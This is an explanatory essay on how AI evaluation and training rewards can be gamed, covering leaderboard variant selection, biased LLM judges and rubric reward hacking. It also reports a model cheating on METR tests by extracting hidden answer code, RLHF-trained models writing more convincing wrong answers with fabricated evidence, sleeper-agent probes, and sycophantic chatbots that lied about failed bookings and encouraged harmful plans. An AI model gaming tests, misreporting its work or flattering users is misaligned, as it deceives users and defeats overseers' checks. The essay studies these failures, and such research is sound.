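The best-known chatbot leaderboard began in 2023 as an academic project called Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena, and is now a company called Arena. According to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026), every major AI laboratory uses the leaderboard, and the company's paid evaluation service has reached $100 million in annualised revenue.

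### How votes become a rating

A visitor to Arena enters a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one or for a tie. Simply counting wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena instead fits a Bradley–Terry model, which gives every model a rating R and assumes that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

The fitted ratings are those that make the actual votes most probable. A lead of 100 points means the higher-rated model should win 64 per cent of its votes against the other, and a lead of 10 points means 51.4 per cent.

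A difference of ten points can still separate models by several places. In the mid-November 2026 ranking in ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), the third-place model had 1511 points and the eighth-place model had 1501. The top two models had 1526 and 1522 points, with margins of error of 10 and 5, so ITHome treated them as tied.

### Publishing the best of many private variants

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the votes for a model are a fair sample of how it performs. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argue that private testing violates this assumption. They analysed about 2 million votes on 243 models and found that some developers had tested several unreleased variants under anonymous labels and published only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 variants shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 in the first three months of 2025. The researchers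 found no private tests by academic laboratories.

Testing several variants of a model and publishing only the highest rating is best-of-n selection applied to whole models. It inflates the published rating even if all the variants are equally good. Suppose a developer tests 27 identical variants, and each rating has a 95 per cent margin of error of 20 points, or a standard deviation of about 10. The highest of the 27 ratings is on average 2 standard deviations above the true value, so the published rating is about 20 points too high. A rival that submits a single model would usually rank lower even if its model were 15 points better.

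Singh and colleagues tried this on a small scale. Most of them worked for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard. They submitted the same model twice, and it received 1052 points under one label and 1069 under the other, with four models ranked between them. Two variants of a larger model received 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

Arena replied that the margins of error for the identical models overlapped, so their scores were not evidence of a real difference. That is correct, but a developer that publishes only the higher score benefits from this random variation.

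Arena's argument about the size of the effect is stronger. Singh and colleagues give inconsistent figures for their simulation: a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena pointed out that the gain depends on how much the simulated scores vary, which the researchers had chosen themselves. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would shrink towards zero as new votes arrived. Eleven points is more than the gap between third and eighth place in November 2026. Arena also denied favouring large companies, saying that any developer could test as many variants as its capacity allowed and that Arena had helped Cohere test nine.

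New votes correct for luck, but if voters prefer how one of the 27 variants writes, that variant will keep its advantage however many votes it receives. Arena considers this a benefit, because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. Whether it is a benefit depends on how closely voters' preferences match the quality that users need.

Developers can also train on data from Arena. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data. In an experiment, they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70 per cent, and its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. Its performance on other tasks improved little. Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an LLM judge, so the result does not show that human voters would have preferred the model.

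### The Llama 4 variant and the rules that followed

In April 2025, a version of Meta's new Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on the LMArena leaderboard, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Meta released a different version to the public. In a statement reproduced on Simon Willison's blog (2025), LMArena's operators wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that the ranked version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Meta had partly disclosed the difference in its launch announcement, which Willison also quoted, by crediting the score of 1417 to an "experimental chat version".

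The operators published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The variant consistently wrote longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, The Decoder reported. The operators then tested the public version, which ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to AI News. Meta said that it had optimised the variant for "conversationality". The variant appealed to voters much more than the public version did, but it is unclear how much of that appeal came from length and emoticons, because the two versions may have differed in other ways.

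LMArena tightened its rules on models tested before release. Under its *Leaderboard Policy* of September 2025, a privately tested model's score remains preliminary until enough people have voted on the model after its release. The version that Arena published in April 2026 also covers models that appear on the site shortly before their public release. The developer must confirm in writing that the model on the site is identical to the one released, and Arena removes the model if the two differ.

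Arena still lets developers test several variants and receive the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked it to publish every score and to set a public limit on the number of variants tested at once, for example three. The current rules make it harder to win votes with one model and release another, but a developer can still release whichever variant voters like best.

### What LLM judges prefer

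Arena no longer relies only on human votes. On its separate leaderboard for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools, an LLM judge has decided since October 2026 which of an agent's commands failed. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* also describes a flaw in an earlier score for steerability. The score measured only whether a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit. Arena changed the score in September 2026 so that getting things right the first time also counts.

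LLM judges have stylistic preferences too. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other in markdown, with elements such as headings and bullet points. In other pairs, one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. An unbiased judge would have called each pair a tie. In the table, +1 means the judge always chose the formatted or longer answer, −1 means it always chose the other one, and 0 means it had no overall preference.

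| Judge | Preference for markdown | Preference for length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

People did not share most judges' strong preference for markdown. On a sample of 30 pairs, two human annotators chose the formatted answer 57 per cent of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73 to 97 per cent of the time. The judges' preference for length is harder to assess, because a longer answer may be more complete. When Soumik cut answers short, all five judges chose the complete version in at least 88 per cent of pairs.

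The evidence on whether judges prefer their own style is mixed. Soumik found no consistent preference for answers from the judge's own model family. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), which tested judges that also process images, found that these judges tended to score their own answers higher.

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, tested newer judges than these on questions with known answers. They rewrote the wrong answers to look better and left the right ones plain or made them sound hesitant. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the right answer 99.0 per cent of the time when the wrong one sounded confident, and 97.6 per cent when it had professional formatting, but only 78.8 per cent when it cited invented studies and institutions. Gemma 4 26B, a smaller open model, scored 92.8, 91.2 and 51.0 per cent in the same three conditions, so with false citations it did about as well as guessing.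 Some of these errors may reflect difficult questions.

Confidence may have more influence when no answer is clearly correct, a case Yin and colleagues did not test. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) cites earlier work in which LLM judges gave answers lower scores for expressing uncertainty, while people did not. A model trained on those scores would learn not to express uncertainty. Researchers have also got high scores on automatic benchmarks with answers that had no relevant content.

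Warning the judge about a bias improves its verdicts. When warned about false authority, Claude Opus 4.6 chose the right answer 90.6 per cent of the time, compared with 78.8 per cent without the warning. Asking the judge to review its verdict for bias improved results for 20 of the 21 combinations of model and bias that Yin and colleagues tested, but it corrected only 28 of Claude's 106 errors on false authority. Typically, the judge identified the citation as invented and the claim as false, but still concluded that its verdict was unbiased. A separate model trained to detect four known biases made the verdicts worse in five of nine tests on biases it had not been trained to detect.

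Soumik's most successful method had the judge reason step by step with a rubric and compare each pair of answers in both orders. The best configuration matched human verdicts only 71 per cent of the time.

### Training against a rubric

Developers can use reinforcement learning to train a model on mathematics by checking its final answers. Medical advice can't be checked this simply, so developers may instead use a rubric that lists criteria for each question and assigns points to each criterion. An LLM judge decides which criteria the answer meets, and the reward is the points earned divided by the total available. For example, a rubric on treating a child's fever might give 3 points for stating the maximum dose of a medicine, 2 for explaining when to see a doctor and 1 for not recommending aspirin. An answer that meets the first two criteria but recommends aspirin would still score 5 out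 of 6.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, distinguished two ways rubric-based training can go wrong. The judge may misapply the rubric, or the rubric may leave out something important. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on medical and science questions. One set of runs used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and another used the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 marked the same answers with the same rubrics, but its marks did not affect training.

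Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39 to 65 per cent on the medical questions and from 63 to 75 per cent on the science questions. The training reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. With GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15 and 28 per cent and did not trend upwards. Two larger versions of Qwen, trained on the medical questions with GPT-4o-mini, showed the same pattern as the small one.

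Before training, GPT-4o-mini had wrongly credited only about 10 per cent of all medical criteria. This is not directly comparable with the later figures, which cover only newly credited criteria. Still, the contrast fits what Raychev and colleagues found about judges that do well on a fixed test set.

The weaker judge made about seven times as many errors, but both made the same kinds in similar proportions. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied something it should have stated, or covered the right topic without making the required point. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end.

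Mahmoud and colleagues then asked the panel to compare answers from before and after the medical training with GPT-OSS-120B. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of questions when it had the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4 per cent when it did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

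The likely reason is that about 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and under 9 per cent rewarded them for being correct or for avoiding something undesirable. It is easier to list the facts an answer should contain than all the ways it could mislead. During training, answers became longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. This evidence is correlational, and the researchers trained only one model for each setting. The panel members are also LLM judges with their own biases, but a general preference for longer answers would have favoured the trained model, so it cannot explain why the panel preferred the original.

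In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a judge known biases to identify when a model started to exploit them. This setup can test methods for detecting reward hacking, although in practice a judge's biases are unknown and several may act at once.

### When cheating changes a capability estimate

The organisation METR (2026) measures the length of software tasks that AI models can complete, where length is the time a skilled person would need. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR calls it cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task as intended.

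In June 2026, METR reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model it had tested with its standard setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, it used intermediate submissions to obtain information about the hidden tests. Its estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts:

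| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | beyond the suite's reliable range |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving those attempts out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. All three figures depend on METR having detected the cheating.

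Estimates like this help people decide which precautions a model needs. METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, but it based this conclusion on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in capabilities. It also warned that a future model that showed fewer signs of misconduct might have learned to evade detection.

### What the remedies leave open

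Style correction adds the difference in length or formatting between two answers to the Bradley–Terry fit, which estimates how much that difference affects the vote and removes the effect from the ratings. In May 2026, Arena used the same technique on one group of votes to correct two other biases, one towards the model on the left and one towards models from the organisation whose model had written the earlier answers in the conversation. The technique works only for features that someone has thought to measure, so a developer can still gain votes through flattery or unjustified confidence. It can also take away deserved credit if a model's answers are longer because they are more complete.

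A held-out grader is a judge that is not used in training and can reveal when a model has adapted to the training judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a stronger judge from another model family as its held-out grader, but cautions that its verdicts are not ground truth. Zhou's experiments with mathematics answers showed how often judges from different families can accept the same mistakes. The grader also stops being independent once a developer uses its scores to choose which version to keep, because that is another form of best-of-n selection.

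Mahmoud and colleagues propose a check that needs no outside grader. They show the model the rubric, collect its answers and measure how much less likely it would have been to write them without the rubric. This gap should shrink as the model learns to meet the criteria unprompted. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the gap stopped shrinking at about the point where the panel's score peaked, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop training. But it cannot reveal a flaw in the rubric. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the gap kept shrinking until the end of training, although the panel preferred the original model when judging without the rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) addresses flawed rubrics by repairing them before training begins.

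Hidden test sets prevent a model from memorising the answers. Arena's visitors constantly supply new questions, but Arena shares conversations with developers that test unreleased models, so those developers can still train for the kinds of questions visitors ask. A test is harder to keep hidden when the model runs code in the environment that holds it, as GPT-5.6 Sol did.

Style has less influence on the score when answers can be checked. In 2026, Arena added a factuality score based on checking verifiable claims extracted from answers, according to Mehr News' *رتبه بندی مدلهای هوش مصنوعی*. A model could still score well with true statements that leave out what the user most needed to know.

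## When training on human approval makes wrong answers more convincing

Human raters sometimes approve wrong answers, so a model trained on their approval might learn to write wrong answers that they approve more often. Wen and colleagues tested whether this happens under RLHF when nobody instructs the model to deceive. They chose two tasks with known answers to compare what people approved with what was correct. A later examination of their code raised serious doubts about how typical their training was.

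### Reading questions and programming problems

The first task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. Wen and colleagues kept two options for each question, the correct one and the most popular wrong one. Groups of three to five people with no time limit had established which was correct. The model, Llama-2-7B, had to pick an option and argue for it. The second task used APPS, a set of programming problems. DeepSeek-Coder-7B wrote a Python program for each problem, and the program counted as correct only if it passed every unit test. Each unit test ran the program on one input and checked the output, and problems had 34 tests on average.

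Wen and colleagues first trained both models to imitate good examples, then trained them further with PPO. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, a task-specific one trained on people's verdicts on arguments about QuALITY questions and a general one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. People in a pilot study checked each program with only 2.4 simple tests on average, so the researchers rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests. This rule correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, close to the correlation between two people's verdicts (0.63). Full correctness correlated with human verdicts at only 0.49.

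People then judged answers that each model had written before and after RLHF to 250 problems per task, without knowing which version had written them. The 35 reading evaluators came from Upwork and were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They could see the passage and had three minutes per question. The 10 programming evaluators studied computer science or electronic engineering, and had ten minutes to read a program and run their own tests. Wen and colleagues had selected both groups by training more people and dropping anyone who was careless or simply agreed with the model.

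Reading evaluators earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one. Programming evaluators earned $9 for a correct judgement at full confidence, $4 for a correct one at 75 per cent confidence, and $2 for choosing "unsure". A wrong judgement paid $2 at 75 per cent confidence and $1 at full confidence. An evaluator who was guessing would therefore earn $5 on average by claiming full confidence, but only $2 by choosing "unsure". Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage people from choosing "unsure", and warn against reading the stated confidence as a probability.

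### More approval without more correct answers

RLHF raised approval in all three settings, while correctness barely moved.

| Setting | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

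The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so a change in which problems it failed cannot explain the increase. With the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong 58.5 per cent of the time on questions with two options, which is worse than chance. Before RLHF, they had done little better than chance. A passage of 5,000 tokens takes about a quarter of an hour to read, so most evaluators must have relied heavily on the model's argument.

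Most evaluators made more errors after RLHF, so a few gullible people could not have produced these results. Error rates rose for 71 and 76 per cent of the reading evaluators in the two settings and for 90 per cent of the programming evaluators, although with only ten people the programming result was barely significant. The evaluators also kept up their effort. Reading evaluators used their full three minutes both before and after RLHF, while programming evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF (558 seconds against 540) and ran slightly more tests.

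### What the models learned to do

The reading model invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but did so more convincingly afterwards. On a question about what would follow from redirecting funds towards open-access journals, both versions chose the wrong option. The earlier version gave a general argument about publishers' income, while the later one supplied quotations full of economic statistics, which Wen and colleagues classify as fabricated. An evaluator accepted the later answer and cited the statistics as the reason. In other cases the model picked out real fragments of the passage that seemed to support the wrong option.

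The model's arguments also became more consistent. Before RLHF, it sometimes defended one option and then concluded in favour of the other, which made the error easy to spot. Afterwards, it argued for one wrong option throughout, and its mistakes about cause and effect were harder to notice.

Before RLHF, the model's incorrect programs typically failed the first test an evaluator tried. Afterwards, they could pass all three to five of the evaluator's tests, even though the model had never seen them. In one example, the program written after RLHF passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3 per cent for the program written before. The evaluator could find the fault in the earlier program by reading it, because the model had divided the code into clear parts. Incorrect programs written after RLHF had fewer such parts, more tangled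 logic and fewer of the conspicuous errors that people look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

Wen and colleagues measured how program structure changed across many programs, but their account of the arguments in the reading task rests on selected examples and evaluators' comments. Neither kind of evidence shows that the models intended to mislead anyone, because training could have produced these changes just by favouring whatever features made wrong answers score well.

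### Training on correctness, and a detector for planted deception

Reinforcement learning might make a model more persuasive whatever the reward. To check this, Wen and colleagues trained the models again with true correctness as the reward and had people judge answers to 160 of the 250 problems. This time correctness rose, while approval rose slightly or fell. Evaluators accepted more wrong answers than before, but the increase was much smaller than under the original rewards. On the reading task, the reward did not depend on the model's arguments, which mostly failed to convince evaluators, and they often chose "unsure". Programming evaluators became more confident, and their confidence matched their accuracy better.

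The control suggests that the flawed rewards were the cause and shows that the training code could improve correctness. Zhou ran a similar control with an LLM judge. When the model was rewarded for matching the known answer, accuracy rose by 3 points and the gap between the judge's pass rate and accuracy barely changed. Neither control is a general remedy, because developers use human or model approval when they have no answer key.

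Wen and colleagues also tested a probe, a small classifier that detects a pattern in a model's internal activity. Earlier researchers had built one to catch a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs when a trigger appears in its prompt. They recorded how the model's activity differed when it answered yes and no to a question about whether it was a helpful AI, and looked for the same difference while it wrote code. The probe's AUROC was 99.3 per cent, which is the probability that it would rank a randomly chosen flawed program as more suspicious than a randomly chosen sound one.

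A similar probe did little better than chance on the programs written after ordinary RLHF, even after Wen and colleagues replaced the simple comparison with a small neural network and searched for the best settings. A detector's success on planted deception is therefore poor evidence that it will find misleading errors that arise in training. One possible explanation, which the experiment cannot confirm or rule out, is that there was no deception to find. A sleeper agent's internal activity can reflect the trigger, whereas a model that has learned to write programs that pass simple tests may have no internal sign that a particular program is wrong.

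### What the model and the reward model could not see

RLHF can teach a model to answer correctly only if the model can work out the answer and the reward model can recognise it. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, found that neither condition held for most of the reading questions. They posted their critique on the forum LessWrong in December 2025, and the ICLR 2026 blog track later published it.

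Chandna and colleagues examined the code and reported that the reward models received the question, the two options and the argument, but not the passage. The original paper's list of training inputs also omits the passage. The reward models could therefore score an argument on how plausible it sounded but not on whether the passage supported it. The model being trained did receive the passage, but the code cut it to about 480 tokens, a tenth of the average length. When Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check the shortened passages, it classified 86 to 88 per cent as lacking enough information to determine the answer. In their reproduction of the training, the model ended up giving the same letter in about 98 per cent of its answers.

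They then repeated the training with the general reward model and gave both models the full passage. This required switching to Llama 3.1, which can take longer inputs, and they also had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. In the original experiment it had fallen from about 52 to about 50 per cent.

To separate the effects of these changes, they cut the passages again but kept the new model and prompts. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the passage explains most of the improvement. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, which contradicts their statement that the missing text caused all of the reward hacking. The new model or prompts must have played a part. They also count reward hacking only when accuracy falls, which leaves out cases where the reward rises and accuracy stays near chance.

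Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three settings, and their model still answered 28 per cent of questions wrongly. They did not repeat the human evaluation, so nobody tested whether those wrong answers had become more convincing. The original control also suggests that some learning was possible despite the shortened passages. The model improved there when it was rewarded for correctness, and if Wen and colleagues used the same passages, it may have done so by using cues in the options.

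The programming result holds up better. The experiment cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. But in the LessWrong version of the critique, Chandna and colleagues write that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. However, a developer with the full set of tests would not reward a program for passing only the two simplest.

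That version also includes a reply from Wen and colleagues, who write that they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who cannot check a long article in the time they have. They add that popular software for reinforcement learning commonly shortens inputs, although the leading laboratories probably have the resources to avoid this. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper mentioned neither choice. They also note that in earlier experiments, judges who lacked the passage had other help, such as a debate between two models or a tool that verified quotations.

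The reply describes a real problem, since people often rate answers they cannot check. But the evaluators in this experiment did have the passage, so the reward model had less information than the people it was meant to imitate. The paper also presented its training as standard practice. The reading results are best taken as showing that RLHF can make errors more convincing when the model cannot find the right answer and the reward cannot identify it, but they are a poor guide to how often this happens in a well-built system. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

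### Evidence from later and larger models

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF on questions where misleading language is tempting. After RLHF, the share of answers with the top rating rose by 48 per cent, to more than 80 per cent. Four kinds of misleading language also became more common: empty rhetoric, vague "weasel words", unverified claims, and paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. The increases were substantial on a benchmark about a marketplace and smaller, between 4.1 and 9.8 per cent, on one about political neutrality. These figures describe the model's language and do not show whether anyone came to believe something false.

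Zhou's experiments with mathematics answers give some idea of how the effect changes with capability, although the evaluators were LLM judges. When models answered without written reasoning, training made wrong answers more convincing for larger models too. The share of wrong answers that the untrained judge accepted rose from 44 to 93 per cent for a model with 8 billion parameters, and from 60 to 89 per cent for one with 14 billion. When Zhou let a 4-billion-parameter model reason in writing, its accuracy before training was 84 per cent, and the gap between its pass rate and accuracy after training was only about 9 points. Wrong answers were rarer, but the judge still accepted 54 per cent of them.

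Neither study repeats the human experiment with a current frontier model, so the effect on people could be larger or smaller today.

### More time, debate and other help for evaluators

Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limits. More time would probably help people who have the evidence in front of them, since the answer key for QuALITY came from people with the full passage and no time limit. More time is less useful without the evidence. The people whose verdicts trained the task-specific reward model had no time limit but had not seen the whole passage, and training on their verdicts still made people accept many more wrong answers.

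Experts miss many errors when they check a model's judgements. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings with planted errors. They disagreed with 44 per cent of the planted errors and 10 per cent of the correct ratings.

In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers, and a person or a weaker model decides between them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes a mixed record for this method. In early experiments on QuALITY, short debates did not help people answer questions. Debate later worked better than a single AI adviser when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not. When the judge and debaters had the same information, debate did not consistently improve on letting the judge answer directly.

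Carro and colleagues compared debate with a single adviser in experiments with 507 people on ten unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life. In the debates, one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement and another for a false one, in three turns of up to 100 words each. About half of the participants started with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. With a single adviser, who argued for the false statement half the time, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The adviser condition resembles RLHF, where a rater sees one model's case for its own answer. The comparison probably overstates debate's advantage a little, because the debate group's accuracy began below chance and had more room to improve.

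*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found that people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than after hearing one adviser. Debate helped both sceptics and people who accepted the scientific consensus, but the benefits were clearest for those who accepted it.

Combining several people's verdicts helped further. When Carro and colleagues grouped participants and weighted their votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 per cent before the debate to 65.3 per cent after it. Having participants discuss the debate added nothing. But voting cannot correct mistakes that most voters share.

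Confidence is a similarly limited guide to whether a verdict is right. Among participants who were at least 85 per cent confident after the debate, 75.0 per cent were right, compared with 61.3 per cent of everyone in the same sample. A developer might therefore train only on confident verdicts, which would mean discarding nearly three-quarters of all verdicts. But this filter would still let through wrong answers that evaluators accept with full confidence, and RLHF increased the number of these in Wen and colleagues' reading task.

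Debate is less reliable when the judge is a model. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate helps if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge still checks the answer for itself. In one unsuccessful pairing, the judge, gpt-oss, verified answers in 67 to 82 per cent of cases without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 per cent when it could read a critic's arguments.

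Carro and colleagues did not train their debaters on the judges' verdicts, and debaters trained that way could learn to exploit the judge. They cite a 2026 experiment in which debaters did so, even though debate training also improved accuracy in mathematics. But they also credit *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) with the first evidence that training through debate reduces reward hacking compared with ordinary reinforcement learning from AI feedback. In that method, one model proposes a solution, another criticises it and the first replies before the judge decides.

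Zhou found a simpler safeguard for mathematics. A judge that had to commit to its own answer before using the model's answer accepted 1.2 per cent of wrong answers, compared with 71.9 per cent when it was only told to recompute the solution. When Zhou used the judge's independent answers as the training reward, acceptance of wrong answers stayed at zero. The protection depends on the judge's ability, because a judge that answers independently accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake. It helps little with questions the judge cannot answer, which are the ones debate is meant for.

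## Chatbots trained on their users' ratings

A chatbot's users judge answers about their own quarrels, plans and health, whereas paid evaluators, like those who accepted more wrong answers after RLHF, usually judge answers to someone else's questions. The model may also have a good deal of information about its users. Users rate answers by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, so developers can collect ratings cheaply and continuously. But the ratings can also reward sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear even when it is inaccurate or against their interests.

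### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In the first of its two published accounts of what had happened, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April), OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

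The second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), was published on 2 May and gives a timeline. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday it had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI, the withdrawn model flattered users, validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

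OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and brought in fresher data. Each change looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user feedback probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

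A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose a candid answer scores 7 on the primary signal and 5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If user approval makes up a tenth of the reward, the candid answer earns the higher reward, 6.8 to 6.3. If it makes up three-tenths, the flattering answer earns more with the same scores, 6.9 to 6.4.

### Why the tests looked good

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of test questions, generally gave good results, but none of the evaluations it required before a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, and the small number of users who received the new version seemed to like it. Such tests rely on side-by-side preferences, usage patterns, and thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update had added the same kind of ratings to the reward, so the A/B test was a poor check on whether the model had learned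 to please its raters.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable numbers and launched the update because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, as grounds for blocking a launch even when the metrics look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing and let volunteers try some models early. In its first account, OpenAI had promised to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily when using feedback and to let users choose among several default personalities. Both accounts appeared within days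 of the withdrawal, too early to show whether any of these changes worked.

Outside observers also described the behaviour. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports users' complaints that the model had become obsequious, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* reports that it endorsed harmful statements. The explanation of the cause comes from OpenAI, but neither of its accounts describes an experiment that removed the new reward and kept the other changes. Such an experiment would be needed to show how much the users' ratings contributed.

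### Training a model on simulated users

Five months before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) published *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, which tested this kind of training directly. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already had safety training, on ratings from simulated users. A second language model played each user and rated the answers from 1 to 10.

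In each round of training, the latest version of the chatbot held a new set of conversations, and the researchers labelled the highest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then trained the chatbot on these labels with Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which makes the approved answers more probable and the rejected ones less so. Unlike DPO, KTO does not need two answers to the same prompt, so it suits the ratings that developers get from users.

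Williams and colleagues created four kinds of conversation:

- In therapy conversations, users described a temptation such as gambling or violence and rewarded the chatbot for supporting it.
- In booking conversations, the chatbot's booking tool failed, but users could not see the error and tended to give low ratings if the chatbot mentioned it.
- In advice conversations, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and gave higher ratings later if they had tried it and enjoyed it.
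- In political conversations, users rewarded agreement with their opinions.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings. One simulated user was a pharmacist with a gambling habit who was considering selling medication from her pharmacy to pay for lottery tickets. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and advised her to watch the inventory so that nobody would notice. In the booking conversations, the chatbot claimed that failed bookings had succeeded. Three models of different sizes from Google's Gemma 2 family also became more harmful after the same training.

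Real users would not all reward such answers, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population. Most users now rated sound advice more highly, and only a minority, whom the researchers call gameable, rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot received a short profile of each user, and gameable users' profiles suggested that they were gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving the others appropriate advice.

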